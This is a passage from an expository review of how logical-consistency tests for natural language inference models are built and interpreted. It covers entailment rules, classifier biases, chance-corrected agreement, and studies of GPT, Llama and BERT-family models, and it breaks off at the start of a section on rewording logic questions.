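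The strict reading has trouble with impossible premises. No possible situation makes "Rex is bigger than himself" true, so none makes it true while some other sentence is false. It therefore entails every sentence and, by the same reasoning, contradicts every sentence. *Conditionals*, a set of notes on modal logic, gives the example "If there are finitely many primes, I will win the jackpot", which is true on the strict account because there are necessarily infinitely many primes.

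Blanck and colleagues' third reading, which they call "existential import", avoids this by also requiring that P be possible, written ◇P, for P to entail or contradict H. A pair with an impossible premise therefore counts as neutral. This reading suits SNLI, whose premises are captions of real photographs.

The four transitivity rules still hold after this change, but symmetry of contradiction does not. Let P be "Rex is a spaniel" and H be "Rex is bigger than himself". P is possible, but P and H cannot both be true, so P contradicts H. When the pair is reversed, H becomes the premise. H is impossible, so the reversed pair is neutral.

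Symmetry fails only when H is impossible, because if H is possible, the reversed pair meets both conditions for a contradiction. Reflexivity also fails for impossible sentences, since they no longer entail themselves.

A weaker rule replaces symmetry: if P contradicts H, then H does not entail P, or C(P, H) → ¬E(H, P). If H did entail P, H would be possible, and a situation that made H true would also make P true, but the two can't be true together. The rule fails on the strict reading, where an impossible H both contradicts and entails P.

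One can also repair the strict conditional by requiring both parts to be contingent, meaning neither necessary nor impossible. *Consequential Implication and the Implicative Conditional* (Gomes, Pizzi and Raidl, 2025) discusses this stronger version. A definition of contradiction with that requirement would treat the two sentences alike, so contradiction would remain symmetric.

These repairs matter only for unusual sentences, because the strict and existential import readings give the same label to every pair in which both sentences can be true.

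### A published rule that is not valid

Blanck and colleagues also show that a rule from an existing benchmark is invalid in general. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, wanted to test transitivity on SNLI's own labels. The transitivity rules need a chain in which one pair's hypothesis is the next pair's premise, but SNLI has only pairs that share a premise. Jang and colleagues therefore rewrote two of the rules:

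- E(P, H) ∧ C(P, Z) → C(H, Z): if P entails H and contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z.
- N(P, H) ∧ C(P, Z) → ¬E(H, Z): if P is neutral towards H and contradicts Z, then H does not entail Z.

The rule that starts from an entailment is the invalid one. If P entails H and contradicts Z, it doesn't follow that H contradicts Z. For example, "Rex is a spaniel" entails "Rex is a dog" and contradicts "Rex is a poodle", but "Rex is a dog" does not contradict "Rex is a poodle". The inference would be valid if H entailed P. The rule that starts from a neutral pair is valid. P and H can both be true, and Z is then false because P contradicts Z, so H doesn't entail Z.

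Jang and colleagues noticed that the rewritten rules failed on some items, so they showed each item to three human raters and kept it only if at least two gave answers that fitted the rule. Their SNLI test set of 2,375 items is therefore reasonably reliable. But a researcher who applied the invalid rule without such a check would penalise a model for correctly answering that a dog can be a poodle.

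### What a classifier learned from SNLI

Blanck and colleagues studied a classifier trained on SNLI's labels to find out which reading those labels fit best. They first had language models write new hypotheses, following instructions like those given to SNLI's workers. Some used an SNLI hypothesis as their premise, which produced the chains that SNLI lacks. The researchers then made more pairs by reversing existing ones and by joining the two ends of a chain.

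The classifier was a variant of RoBERTa. Its training data was SNLI with 75,000 items removed to make room for items written by DeepSeek-R1. The main analysis covers only cases where the classifier had labelled the original pairs correctly, which left between about 2,400 and 3,100 cases for each rule. These are the main results:

| Rule | Valid on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| C(P, H) → C(H, P) | Strict | 79.5% |
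| N(P, H) → ¬C(H, P) | Strict | 91.3% |
| C(P, H) → ¬E(H, P) | Existential import | 99.6% |
| E(P, H) → ¬C(H, P) | Existential import | 97.6% |
| E(P, H) ∧ E(H, Z) → E(P, Z) | Both | 96.8% |
| E(P, H) ∧ C(H, Z) → C(P, Z) | Both | 98.3% |
| N(P, H) ∧ E(H, Z) → ¬C(P, Z) | Both | 97.0% |
| N(P, H) ∧ C(H, Z) → ¬E(P, Z) | Both | 99.7% |

Blanck and colleagues conclude that the existential import reading fits the classifier better, but add that the contributions of the two readings can't yet be fully separated. Their main evidence is that consistency is 79.5% for symmetry and 99.6% for the weaker rule that replaces it.

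But this is not a fair comparison of the two rules. The weaker rule accepts every label that symmetry accepts, and neutral as well, so it would score at least as high whatever the classifier had learned. When Blanck and colleagues reversed 3,023 contradictions, the classifier labelled 79.5% of the reversed pairs contradiction, 20.1% neutral and 0.4% entailment, which gives symmetry a score of 79.5% and the weaker rule 99.6%.

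The two readings differ only when a sentence could never be true. A caption that is false of one photo usually describes something that could happen elsewhere, such as pets sitting on a couch. For a hypothesis like that, the reversed pair must be a contradiction on both readings, so most of the neutral answers count against the classifier unless something else explains them.

It is fairer to compare rules that exclude the same label. Every rule in the study that excludes entailment scored above 99%, whichever reading supports it. Rules that exclude contradiction scored between 88% and 98%. Of these, the two that hold only on the existential import reading scored 97.6% and 95.6%, and the two that hold only on the strict reading scored 91.3% and 88.3%. This slightly favours existential import, but the comparison is still imperfect because the first two rules start from entailments and the other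 two from neutral pairs.

Blanck and colleagues also read 100 of the reversed contradictions, 50 that the classifier had labelled contradiction and 50 that it had labelled neutral. They found "backwards anaphora" in 25 of the neutral pairs but only 8 of the contradiction pairs. If "A man is sleeping" comes before "The man is running", "the man" refers back to the sleeper, so the sentences conflict. In the reverse order, "A man is sleeping" could well introduce somebody else.

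Neutral is then a sensible answer. The classifier hasn't broken the symmetry rule, because the rule assumes that each sentence means the same thing in both positions. If the two samples are typical, the classifier chose neutral for about 44% of the reversed pairs with backwards anaphora and 13% of the others. Seven more pairs in the neutral group are arguably neutral in both directions, which suggests that their original SNLI labels were doubtful.

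Two other results suggest that 79.5% is not a fixed property of SNLI's labels. When Blanck and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier with items from Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1, symmetry rose to 87.3%. Li and colleagues had found much lower symmetry with classifiers based on BERT, an older model. When one of these classifiers labelled a pair of captions a contradiction in at least one order, it gave a different label in the other order about 60% of the time. But Li and colleagues had drawn the captions at random, so nothing established whether the two described the same scene. Without that assumption, it is unclear which pairs are contradictions.

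The transitivity scores were higher, mostly 97 to 98%, but Blanck and colleagues noticed that the classifier tended to repeat the label a hypothesis had carried in an earlier pair. In all four transitivity rules, the second and final pairs have the same hypothesis, Z, so a classifier that ignored premises would give both pairs the same label and never break a rule. Reversing a pair changes the hypothesis, which may partly explain why symmetry scored lower.

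Human labels were less transitive than the classifier's in a small check. Two of the researchers labelled 20 pairs, each made of the first and last sentences of a chain, and their agreed label broke the rules in five cases. In one, the caption described a man getting his feet wet in front of a wall with a picture of a face on it. The chain implied that this entailed "There's a man outdoors", but the researchers chose neutral. A wrong label earlier in the chain could explain such cases. SNLI's entailments are also often plausible rather than certain, and two plausible steps can lead to a doubtful conclusion.

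### Conclusions that new information can defeat

If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, but we should withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers call such an inference defeasible. The people who wrote hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI used their knowledge of the world, so some of the entailments in these corpora are probably defeasible.

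Strict entailment is never defeasible, because it is monotonic. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) defines monotonicity as the principle that whatever follows from a set of sentences also follows from any larger set that contains them. If H is true in every possible situation where P is true, then H is true in every possible situation where P and Q are both true.

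An entailment relation that allows exceptions isn't monotonic, and must therefore sometimes break transitivity too. "P and Q" entails P, so if P entails H, transitivity implies that "P and Q" entails H, which is monotonicity. "Tweety is a penguin" entails "Tweety is a bird", which defeasibly entails "Tweety flies", yet "Tweety is a penguin" contradicts "Tweety flies". A model that gave these three labels would break transitivity even though each label is sensible.

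The right label for the premise "Tweety is a bird" and the hypothesis "Tweety flies" depends on what the test asks. If it asks for strict entailment, the label is neutral, as a defender of the strict rules could argue. If it asks what a sensible reader would conclude, as the corpora do, a model that answers "entailment" has followed its instructions.

Symmetry of contradiction has the same weakness. On the strict reading, "P contradicts H" means "if P, then not H". Reversing the pair gives "if H, then not P", a step logicians call contraposition. Holliday and colleagues list a well-known problem case, in which one can accept "if it's raining, then it's not raining hard" without accepting "if it's raining hard, then it's not raining". Similarly, Rex being a dog is a good reason to think he does not have three legs, but his having three legs is a poor reason to think he isn't a dog.

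The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* notes that most logics for defeasible reasoning give up monotonicity. An earlier version of the entry gives three principles that a well-behaved logic of this kind should still keep: reflexivity, cut and cautious monotony. Together, cut and cautious monotony mean that using a conclusion already drawn as an extra premise should not change what else follows.

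For example, "Tweety is a bird" supports both "Tweety has feathers" and "Tweety flies". Adding that Tweety has feathers should not cancel the conclusion that Tweety flies, but adding that Tweety is a penguin may, because being a penguin does not follow from being a bird. A consistency test for defeasible inferences could use these principles instead of the strict ones.

A model can have a stable concept of a bird even if it infers that a bird can fly but reliably withdraws that conclusion when told the bird is a penguin. A test that required the same answer in both cases would wrongly count this model as inconsistent.

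It is hard to tell, though, which standard a model is applying. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked 28 models, the newest from 2024, whether conclusions like "Tweety flies" followed defeasibly from premises like "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". On average, the models correctly said yes about 80% of the time. Asked whether the conclusion followed deductively, they wrongly said yes about 75% of the time. They said yes equally often when the premise was a universal such as "All birds fly", in which case the conclusion does follow deductively. So adding the word "deductively" to a prompt doesn't ensure that a model will apply the strict standard.

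Models can also keep a conclusion that they should give up. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models general rules about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so that remembered facts couldn't help. They then added one fact at a time and asked after each whether a conclusion still followed. In the tests of general rules with exceptions, they also asked whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. In these tests, GPT-5.1 changed its answer only 3.5% of the time when a new fact meant that a conclusion it had accepted no longer followed. GPT-5-mini correctly said that the fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4% of such cases, but changed its answer in only 20.3%.

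This pattern did not hold in every setting. Qwen3-32B was almost as accurate with defeating facts as with supporting ones when Sadhu and colleagues let it reason at length, but not when they turned that reasoning off. GPT-5-mini's accuracy gap between the two kinds of fact nearly disappeared when the rules concerned properties passed down a hierarchy of categories, such as spaniels, dogs and animals.

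## How much consistency arises by chance or bias

Suppose a model labels three sentences about Rex in a way that obeys every transitivity rule. How far this supports the claim that the model has stable concepts depends on how easily a model without them could have given the same labels. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(answers | stable concept) / P(answers | rival account)

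We update on a test result by multiplying the prior odds of the two accounts by this ratio. If a model with a stable concept would pass 95% of the time and a model that fits the rival account would pass 19% of the time, a pass makes the odds five times more favourable to the stable concept. If both would pass 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence either way. The strength of a consistency score as evidence therefore depends on which rival account is being considered.

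### Models that pass by ignoring the sentences

The simplest way for a model to be consistent without stable concepts is to answer "neutral" to every pair. Every conditional rule in the usual list has an entailment or a contradiction in its "if" part, so a model that never gives either label can't break those rules. It fails only reflexivity, because it labels "Rex is a spaniel" neutral towards itself. A model that always answers "entailment" breaks no rule in the list, though testing it on one obviously neutral pair would reveal the error.

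Li and colleagues address this problem by reporting two rates. The global violation rate is the share of all sentence groups in which a model breaks a rule, and a model can lower it by avoiding the labels that trigger the rules. The conditional rate counts only groups in which the "if" part of some rule holds. The failure rate of about 60% on symmetry of contradiction, for their BERT classifier trained on SNLI, is a conditional rate, and the corresponding global rate was 18.6%. The always-neutral model has a global rate of zero, but its conditional rate is undefined (zero divided by zero) because no rule applied.

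A hypothesis-only classifier is harder to detect. It ignores the premise, but can still score well on datasets where the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. The last two pairs in a transitivity rule, (H, Z) and (P, Z), share a hypothesis, so this classifier gives them the same label. When P entails H, the rules require (P, Z) to have the same label as (H, Z) if that label is entailment or contradiction, and it does. When P is neutral towards H, the rules forbid only labelling one of the two pairs entailment and the other contradiction, which this classifier can't do. It therefore satisfies all four transitivity rules on any sentences.

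Reflexivity and symmetry tests catch a classifier that uses only the hypothesis. Reflexivity requires the label "entailment" whenever a sentence is paired with itself, so the classifier fails on any sentence to which it gives another label. Symmetry requires a contradiction to remain a contradiction when the two sentences are swapped. Suppose the classifier has learned to label hypotheses about cats as contradictions and hypotheses about dogs as entailments. Given the premise "Rex is a dog" and the hypothesis "Rex is a cat", it will correctly label the pair a contradiction, but it will label the reversed pair an entailment.

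A hypothesis-only classifier always passes transitivity tests, so no number of passes can favour stable concepts over it. Reversed contradictions are much better evidence. Suppose a model with stable concepts labels them correctly 95% of the time, and a hypothesis-only classifier does so by chance a third of the time. Each correct label then has a likelihood ratio of 2.85 in favour of stable concepts, and ten independent correct labels have a combined ratio of about 35,000.

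Real classifiers fall somewhere in between. Blanck and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only version of their classifier, which scored 69.8 out of 100 on SNLI, against 90.7 for the full version. So the full classifier uses premises, but its tendency to repeat a hypothesis's earlier label affects its consistency scores. When P entailed H and H contradicted Z, it almost always labelled (P, Z) a contradiction. It labelled the reversed pair (Z, P) a contradiction only 74.3% of the time, although the two sentences conflict in either order if each can be true on its own. Only the forward pair has a hypothesis, Z, that the classifier had already labelled a contradiction.

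A second sign comes from cases where P was neutral towards H and H contradicted Z. The rules then allow (P, Z) to be neutral or a contradiction, and the classifier repeated the contradiction label 87.1% of the time. Some of these answers may be right, since a sentence written to conflict with H may also conflict with P.

### Separate facts and independent errors

A third rival explanation is that the model has no bias towards any label, but has stored each answer as a separate fact and makes its errors independently. If each answer is right with probability *p*, a family of *k* questions is fully correct with probability *p*ᵏ. For five answers that are each right 95% of the time, this is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. So if a model with 95% accuracy gets 77% of five-question families fully correct, that result is no evidence that its answers are connected.

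With the same accuracy, the share of fully correct families could be as low as 75%, if no family contained more than one error, or as high as 95%, if the errors filled whole families. A share well above 77% would show that errors cluster. A shared concept could explain this, because a model that misunderstands "spaniel" should get several questions about spaniels wrong. But errors would also cluster if some families concerned more obscure topics.

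Models' wrong answers are often consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across variants, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. The two models were also consistently wrong on the same items 3.54 times as often as expected by chance. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

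In their counts, about 92.5% of right answers were highly consistent, but so were 60.2% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of correctness. Low consistency was more informative because it occurred in 39.8% of wrong answers and 7.5% of right ones, a ratio of 5.3 in favour of error.

A consistently wrong model may still have a stable concept, like the patient who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh. Or it may have memorised a wrong answer. In a medical test, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* found that models whose judgements agreed more with their earlier output also tended to reproduce more physician-confirmed errors.

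### Both right, both wrong, or one right

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by asking each yes-or-no question in two equivalent wordings. They write R for the share of pairs with both answers right, D for both wrong, and U for exactly one right. Then:

- mean accuracy = R + U/2
- agreement = R + D

In one task, a model had to say whether a goal followed from a set of if-then rules about invented words. With 128 rules, GPT-4o-mini got both answers right in 45.0% of pairs, both wrong in 37.5%, and one right in 17.5%. The two answers were consistent in 82.5% of pairs, but only about 54% of all answers were right, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

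A habit of saying "yes" can produce some of this agreement. If a model says "yes" to a share *q* of questions without regard to their content, two of its answers will match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². For *q* = 0.8, this is 68%. Chance-corrected agreement, written κ, measures how much of the remaining room the model has used:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

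A κ of 0 means that agreement is no higher than the model's fixed preference for certain answers would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini's κ in the example was 0.39, so a fixed preference doesn't fully explain the agreement between its answers, even though they were often wrong. When Jiang and Zhai asked about the order of people in a line, Qwen3.5-9B's answers agreed 75.3% of the time for lines of eight, but its κ averaged 0.00 over all the lengths they tried. κ is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer.

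However, κ does not rule out the model that has stored separate facts. Suppose such a model is right 80% of the time on each wording, makes independent errors, and says "yes" to half the questions. Both answers are right in 64% of pairs and both wrong in 4%, so agreement is 68%. Chance agreement based on the model's "yes" rate is 50%, so κ is 0.36, even though the answers agree more often than chance only because each is usually right. Jiang and Zhai also describe a baseline calculated from the two accuracies. Here it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which accounts for all of the agreement.

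Corrected scores can also be negative. In one test in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, a model had to produce something that was not an example of a concept and later judge its own output. Mistral Large scored −0.44. If chance agreement was 50%, its judgement matched its original output only 28% of the time. A tendency to accept anything as an example could produce a negative score here, and would raise the score on the opposite test, in which the model has to produce an example.

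### How informative each rule is

Some rules are easy to satisfy by guessing. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) defines the chance level of a rule as the share of all possible combinations of "true" and "false" that satisfy it. "If A, then B" fails only when A is true and B is false, so three of the four combinations satisfy it and its chance level is 75%. The paper defines a rule's informativeness, in bits, as −log₂ of its chance level.

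A rule is harder to pass by luck when it rules out a larger share of the possible combinations of true and false. Implication carries 0.415 bits. Transitivity, "if A and B, then C", fails in one of eight combinations and carries 0.193 bits. Exclusive-or, which requires exactly one of two statements to be true, holds in two of four combinations and carries 1 bit.

The same calculation works for the three NLI labels. In this table, the symmetry rule covers both orders of a pair:

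| Rule | Label combinations allowed | Bits | Always-neutral model | Hypothesis-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | 1 of 3 | 1.58 | Always fails | Can fail |
| Symmetry of contradiction | 5 of 9 | 0.85 | Always passes | Can fail |
| Four transitivity rules together | 21 of 27 | 0.36 | Always passes | Always passes |

A model that chose labels at random would satisfy the transitivity rules on 78% of sentence triples. The bits measure only how well a test rules out random guessing, so a model that always answers "neutral" can pass the symmetry test even though that test provides 0.85 bits.

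A violation rate combined across rules can also hide a high rate on one of them. Li and colleagues report that their BERT classifier trained on SNLI broke a transitivity rule in 14.9% of the triples to which at least one applied. But they also report that a BERT-based model broke the rule "if P entails H and H contradicts Z, P contradicts Z" in about 46% of the triples to which that rule applied. A classifier that used only the hypothesis would never have broken this rule, so that model must have been using the premises in some way.

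### Rules applied to a model's probabilities

Richardson and colleagues applied their measures to 12 base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Each test used sentences missing their last word. For example, a model that accepts "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" should also accept "mammal".

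Richardson and colleagues treat "this word is an acceptable continuation" as an event with its own probability. A word's raw probability is a poor measure of this, because the probabilities of all possible next words sum to 1, and many of those words may be acceptable. One small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", but far less after "A computer is an". They therefore raise a word's odds more when the model spreads its probability more widely over plausible continuations.

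They then calculate the probability that a rule holds, treating the events as independent, and correct it for chance:

ρ = (probability that the rule holds − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

A model that accepts "flea" as a completion of "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of" should also accept "insect". The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gave "flea" an adjusted probability of 0.83 and "insect" 0.03.

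1. The rule fails if "flea" is acceptable and "insect" is not, which has probability 0.83 × 0.97 = 0.805.
2. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.195.
3. The corrected score is (0.195 − 0.75) / 0.25, or about −2.2.

The 270-million-parameter version scored 0.94 on the same item. It gave "flea" a probability of only 0.07, so the "if" part of the rule was rarely true. Like the always-neutral model, it scored well largely because the rule rarely applied, so its score isn't evidence of more knowledge about fleas.

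The next table shows how often the smallest and largest Gemma models satisfied each rule with a probability above the rule's chance level, and gives the range over all 12 models.

| Test | Gemma 3, 270M | Gemma 3, 12B | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 81.0% | 40.4% | 35.2–81.0% |
| Implication | 79.7% | 45.2% | 45.2–82.8% |
| Negation | 18.5% | 19.2% | 15.9–23.1% |
| Exclusive categories | 48.7% | 54.7% | 48.7–68.2% |
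| Exclusive locations | 18.5% | 23.8% | 9.1–31.5% |

Implication scores fell as models got larger in all three families. From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, the average probability of the specific word rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while that of the broader word fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The larger models may have learned that people usually complete such sentences with the most specific word.

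The low negation scores are harder to attribute to the method. The test requires a word such as "dog" to be acceptable after exactly one of "A golden retriever is a" and "A golden retriever is not a". The calculation treats acceptability after each phrase as independent, so a model scores above chance only if one probability is above 0.5 and the other is below it. Scores could therefore depend on how the researchers adjusted the probabilities. For exclusive locations, such as Paris being in France or in Germany, another adjustment raised the largest Gemma model's score from 23.8% to 59.4%. But negation scores stayed below 24% for every model under all three adjustments the researchers tried.

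### Whether token probabilities measure belief

The flea example raises a more general doubt about reading beliefs from a model's token probabilities. "Flea" and "insect" are both true completions, but a higher probability for one leaves less for the other. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that what people are likely to say differs from what is likely to be true. For instance, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

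Three probabilities are easy to confuse. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model of ordinary text should give "heads" the probability that writers would use that word next, which may not be 70%. A model trained to guess correctly should output "heads" every time, and so give it a probability near 1. Only a model asked for the chance of heads should output "70%".

On this view, a probability of 0.70 for the label "entailment" doesn't mean that the model is 70% confident. The view also implies that direct and prompted measurements can differ without any fault in the model, as in the study by Hu and Levy, because direct measurements capture which text is likely and prompted ones capture a best answer. Wagner and Abend recommend asking models to state probabilities explicitly, although they concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too.

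Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more sceptical of the methods researchers use to infer a model's confidence, which rely on what the model reports, how often it repeats an answer, or its token probabilities. They think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that these methods may fail to measure a model's degrees of confidence even if it has them.

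One can test the idea by its predictions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then estimated the model's degree of belief as a single number from some of its answers, and used that number to predict the rest.

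For the most capable models, these predictions had concordance scores of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. The probabilities that capable models gave were fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

These results count against the view that capable models answer each prompt independently. They are weaker evidence about concepts, because one number per case could also reflect a superficial feature of that case. A hypothesis-only classifier, which ignores the premise, could give a steady answer about whether "Rex is a dog" follows, but that answer would stay the same if the premise changed from "Rex is a spaniel" to "Rex is a Siamese cat".

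## Tests on families of related questions

Jang and colleagues created BECEL in 2022 because researchers had been testing different kinds of consistency on different tasks. Its 19 tests cover paraphrase, negation, symmetry and transitivity, among others, and none of the 14 trained classifiers they tried did well on all of them. On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same, the smaller BERT model kept its answer in 90% of cases when Jang and colleagues negated one sentence of an equivalent pair. On SNLI, it did so in only 16% of cases, probably because about 68% of the SNLI training hypotheses that contain a negation are labelled "contradiction". In *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (2023), Jang and Lukasiewicz gave samples of these tests to ChatGPT and GPT-4. On SNLI, the two models broke BECEL's transitivity rules in just 2.1% and 2.3% of cases, but changed their answers for 20%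 and 19% of paraphrased hypotheses. ChatGPT also failed on 13% of negated hypotheses, but on only 1.3% when Jang and Lukasiewicz counted just the cases where its original answer had been correct.

That drop shows that tests relying on gold labels can count inaccuracy as inconsistency. If a premise entails "A dog is running", it contradicts "No dog is running", so BECEL requires different answers for the two hypotheses. But a model that wrongly answers "neutral" to the first can also answer "neutral" to the second without contradicting itself. Later studies have tried to check a model's answers against each other instead.

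### Swapping one word for its opposite

In *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, Wu and Last (2025) took premise-hypothesis pairs from existing corpora and replaced one word of each hypothesis with an antonym from WordNet, a lexical database. For example, "Two qualified researchers looked into vehicular accident insurance claims" became a sentence about two unqualified researchers. The model under test then labelled three pairs: premise and hypothesis, hypothesis and altered hypothesis, and premise and altered hypothesis. Wu and Last kept a case only if the model gave the two hypotheses the same label, entailment or contradiction, in both orders. They needed no human labels because they checked only whether the model's labels were consistent with each other.

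They tested four classifiers that others had trained on MNLI. All are small by current standards, and none is a chat model. The table gives the share of MNLI cases in which each classifier broke a rule.

| Rule | BART | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, then entailment, requires entailment | 8.0% | 8.8% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Entailment, then contradiction, requires contradiction | 29.2% | 27.0% | 26.3% | 35.5% |
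| Neutral, then entailment, excludes contradiction | 3.4% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Neutral, then contradiction, excludes entailment | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The violation rates for the two neutral rules are low partly because these rules are easier to satisfy by chance. A random final label would break them only a third of the time, compared with two-thirds for the entailment and contradiction rules. Although the entailment and contradiction rules are equally strict, the classifiers broke the contradiction rule three to four times as often.

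A likely reason is that a classifier can satisfy the entailment rule by giving the altered hypothesis the same label as the original if it treats the new word as making no difference. To satisfy the contradiction rule, it must change its label because of a single word. One classifier judged that "Regulation is a possibility for the future" contradicted the same sentence with "past" in place of "future", but judged that a premise about future regulation entailed both.

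Other violations are less serious. In the example about accident claims, the premise is that two economists studied them, and a classifier labelled "qualified researchers" an entailment and "unqualified researchers" neutral. The neutral label is sensible because the premise doesn't mention qualifications. The classifier's error was treating a plausible conclusion as entailed. Wu and Last's rates count this case the same as the one about regulation.

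Some of the swaps are also faulty. In one sentence "local supplier" became "national supplier", which a classifier treated as a contradiction although a supplier can be both. A wrong label like this doesn't spoil a test of consistency, but a meaningless sentence does, because it has no definite relation to any other sentence. Wu and Last used an automatic checker to filter out nonsense, but when they examined 200 sentences by hand, about 18% of those the checker had passed were unacceptable.

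Wu and Last's RoBERTa model broke the contradiction rule in 22% of SNLI cases, whereas Blanck and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier followed it 98.3% of the time on SNLI. The classifiers had different training data, and Blanck and colleagues counted only chains whose original labels the classifier had got right. The third sentence also came from a different source. Language models wrote Blanck and colleagues' contradictions from scratch, so these may contain words that suggest the label even without the premise. A hypothesis that differs from the original by one word offers fewer such clues. This difference may explain much of the gap, in which case the 98.3% depends heavily on how the sentences were written.

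### Splitting a hypothesis into single claims

A sentence usually makes several claims, and a model's label for the whole should fit its labels for the parts. One SNLI premise describes two young men climbing a tree, and its hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee". The premise entails that there are two people and that they are climbing a tree. It doesn't establish whether they are brothers or whether they are after a Frisbee, so the whole hypothesis is neutral.

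Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, turned this into three rules:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it entails every claim in it.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it contradicts at least one claim.
- If the pair is neutral, the premise is neutral towards at least one claim and contradicts none.

A small Llama model split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI pairs into claims. Each of six models then labelled the full pairs, judged which claims each hypothesis entailed, and labelled the premise against each of those claims.

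GPT-4o labelled 88.5% of the full pairs correctly, and its answers were consistent with the rules on 87.9%. GPT-4o-mini was slightly more accurate, at 89.8%, but less consistent, at 84.0%. GPT-3.5 scored lowest on both measures, with 82.1% accuracy and 74.4% consistency.

All six models were less consistent when their main answer was wrong, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 89.6% to 74.8%, and the larger Llama 3 model's fell from 89.5% to 46.3%. When GPT-4o gave a wrong label, its answers about the parts usually supported that label. Some of these labels may be reasonable readings that differ from the gold label, as Madaan and colleagues found for MNLI. Others may come from a misreading of the scene that affects every answer. More of the Llama model's errors look like slips, since its answers about the parts did not support them.

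The rule for contradictions does not always hold. "Exactly one of Rex and Fido is asleep" contradicts "Rex and Fido are asleep", but it is neutral towards both "Rex is asleep" and "Fido is asleep". Photo captions rarely work like this, so the flaw probably matters little. GPT-4o did have its lowest consistency on pairs it labelled contradictions (79.2%), but the larger Llama model had its highest consistency on pairs it labelled that way (89.5%).

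Srikanth and Rudinger also derived a label for each full pair from a model's labels for the claims. For GPT-4o, this lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 81.9%. The two figures would probably be closer if the model normally reached its overall label by judging each claim and combining the results. However, the claims include stilted sentences such as "There is a purpose for people climbing a tree", which may be harder to judge than the original.

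### The same fact in different situations

A model could also be right about a fact in one situation and wrong about it in another. To measure this, Srikanth and Rudinger used a dataset of defeasible inferences. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise leaves open, and an extra sentence, and the model has to predict whether the extra sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely.

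They identified the claim that each extra sentence affects most, and grouped the items by claim. For example, two items share the claim "The people are tall". In one, hikers' long legs step across several logs at once, and in the other, two men working beside a train can easily touch the top of it. Every model judged the item about the men correctly, but several got the item about the hikers wrong.

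Srikanth and Rudinger measure inferential consistency, the probability that a model gets two items from the same group both right or both wrong. If θ is the model's accuracy within a group, the group's score is θ² + (1 − θ)². The model's score is the average over groups.

This formula allows the same item to be drawn twice, and an item always agrees with itself. The dataset has 1,761 items and 349 distinct claims, or about five items per group, so roughly a fifth of the comparisons are of this kind. GPT-4o was 92.6% accurate. If its errors had fallen at random, without regard to the claim, its score would have been about 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.926² + 0.074²), or 89%. It actually scored 88.7%. The same calculation works for the other models:

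| Model | Accuracy | Inferential consistency | Expected if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| DeBERTa | 91.1% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.0% | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa | 87.4% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.3% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.5% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |

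The calculation is rough, since groups differ in size and some items belong to more than one, but the fit is very close. The scores appear to provide almost no information beyond accuracy, although Srikanth and Rudinger take them to indicate how well a model has internalised each fact. If a model had mastered some facts but not others, its errors would be concentrated in particular groups, and its score would be higher than random errors predict.

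The errors seem to depend on the situation, for example on whether a model connects stepping across logs with being tall. A model with a stable concept of tallness and a model with only many separate associations could both miss that connection, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

### Rewording a logic question

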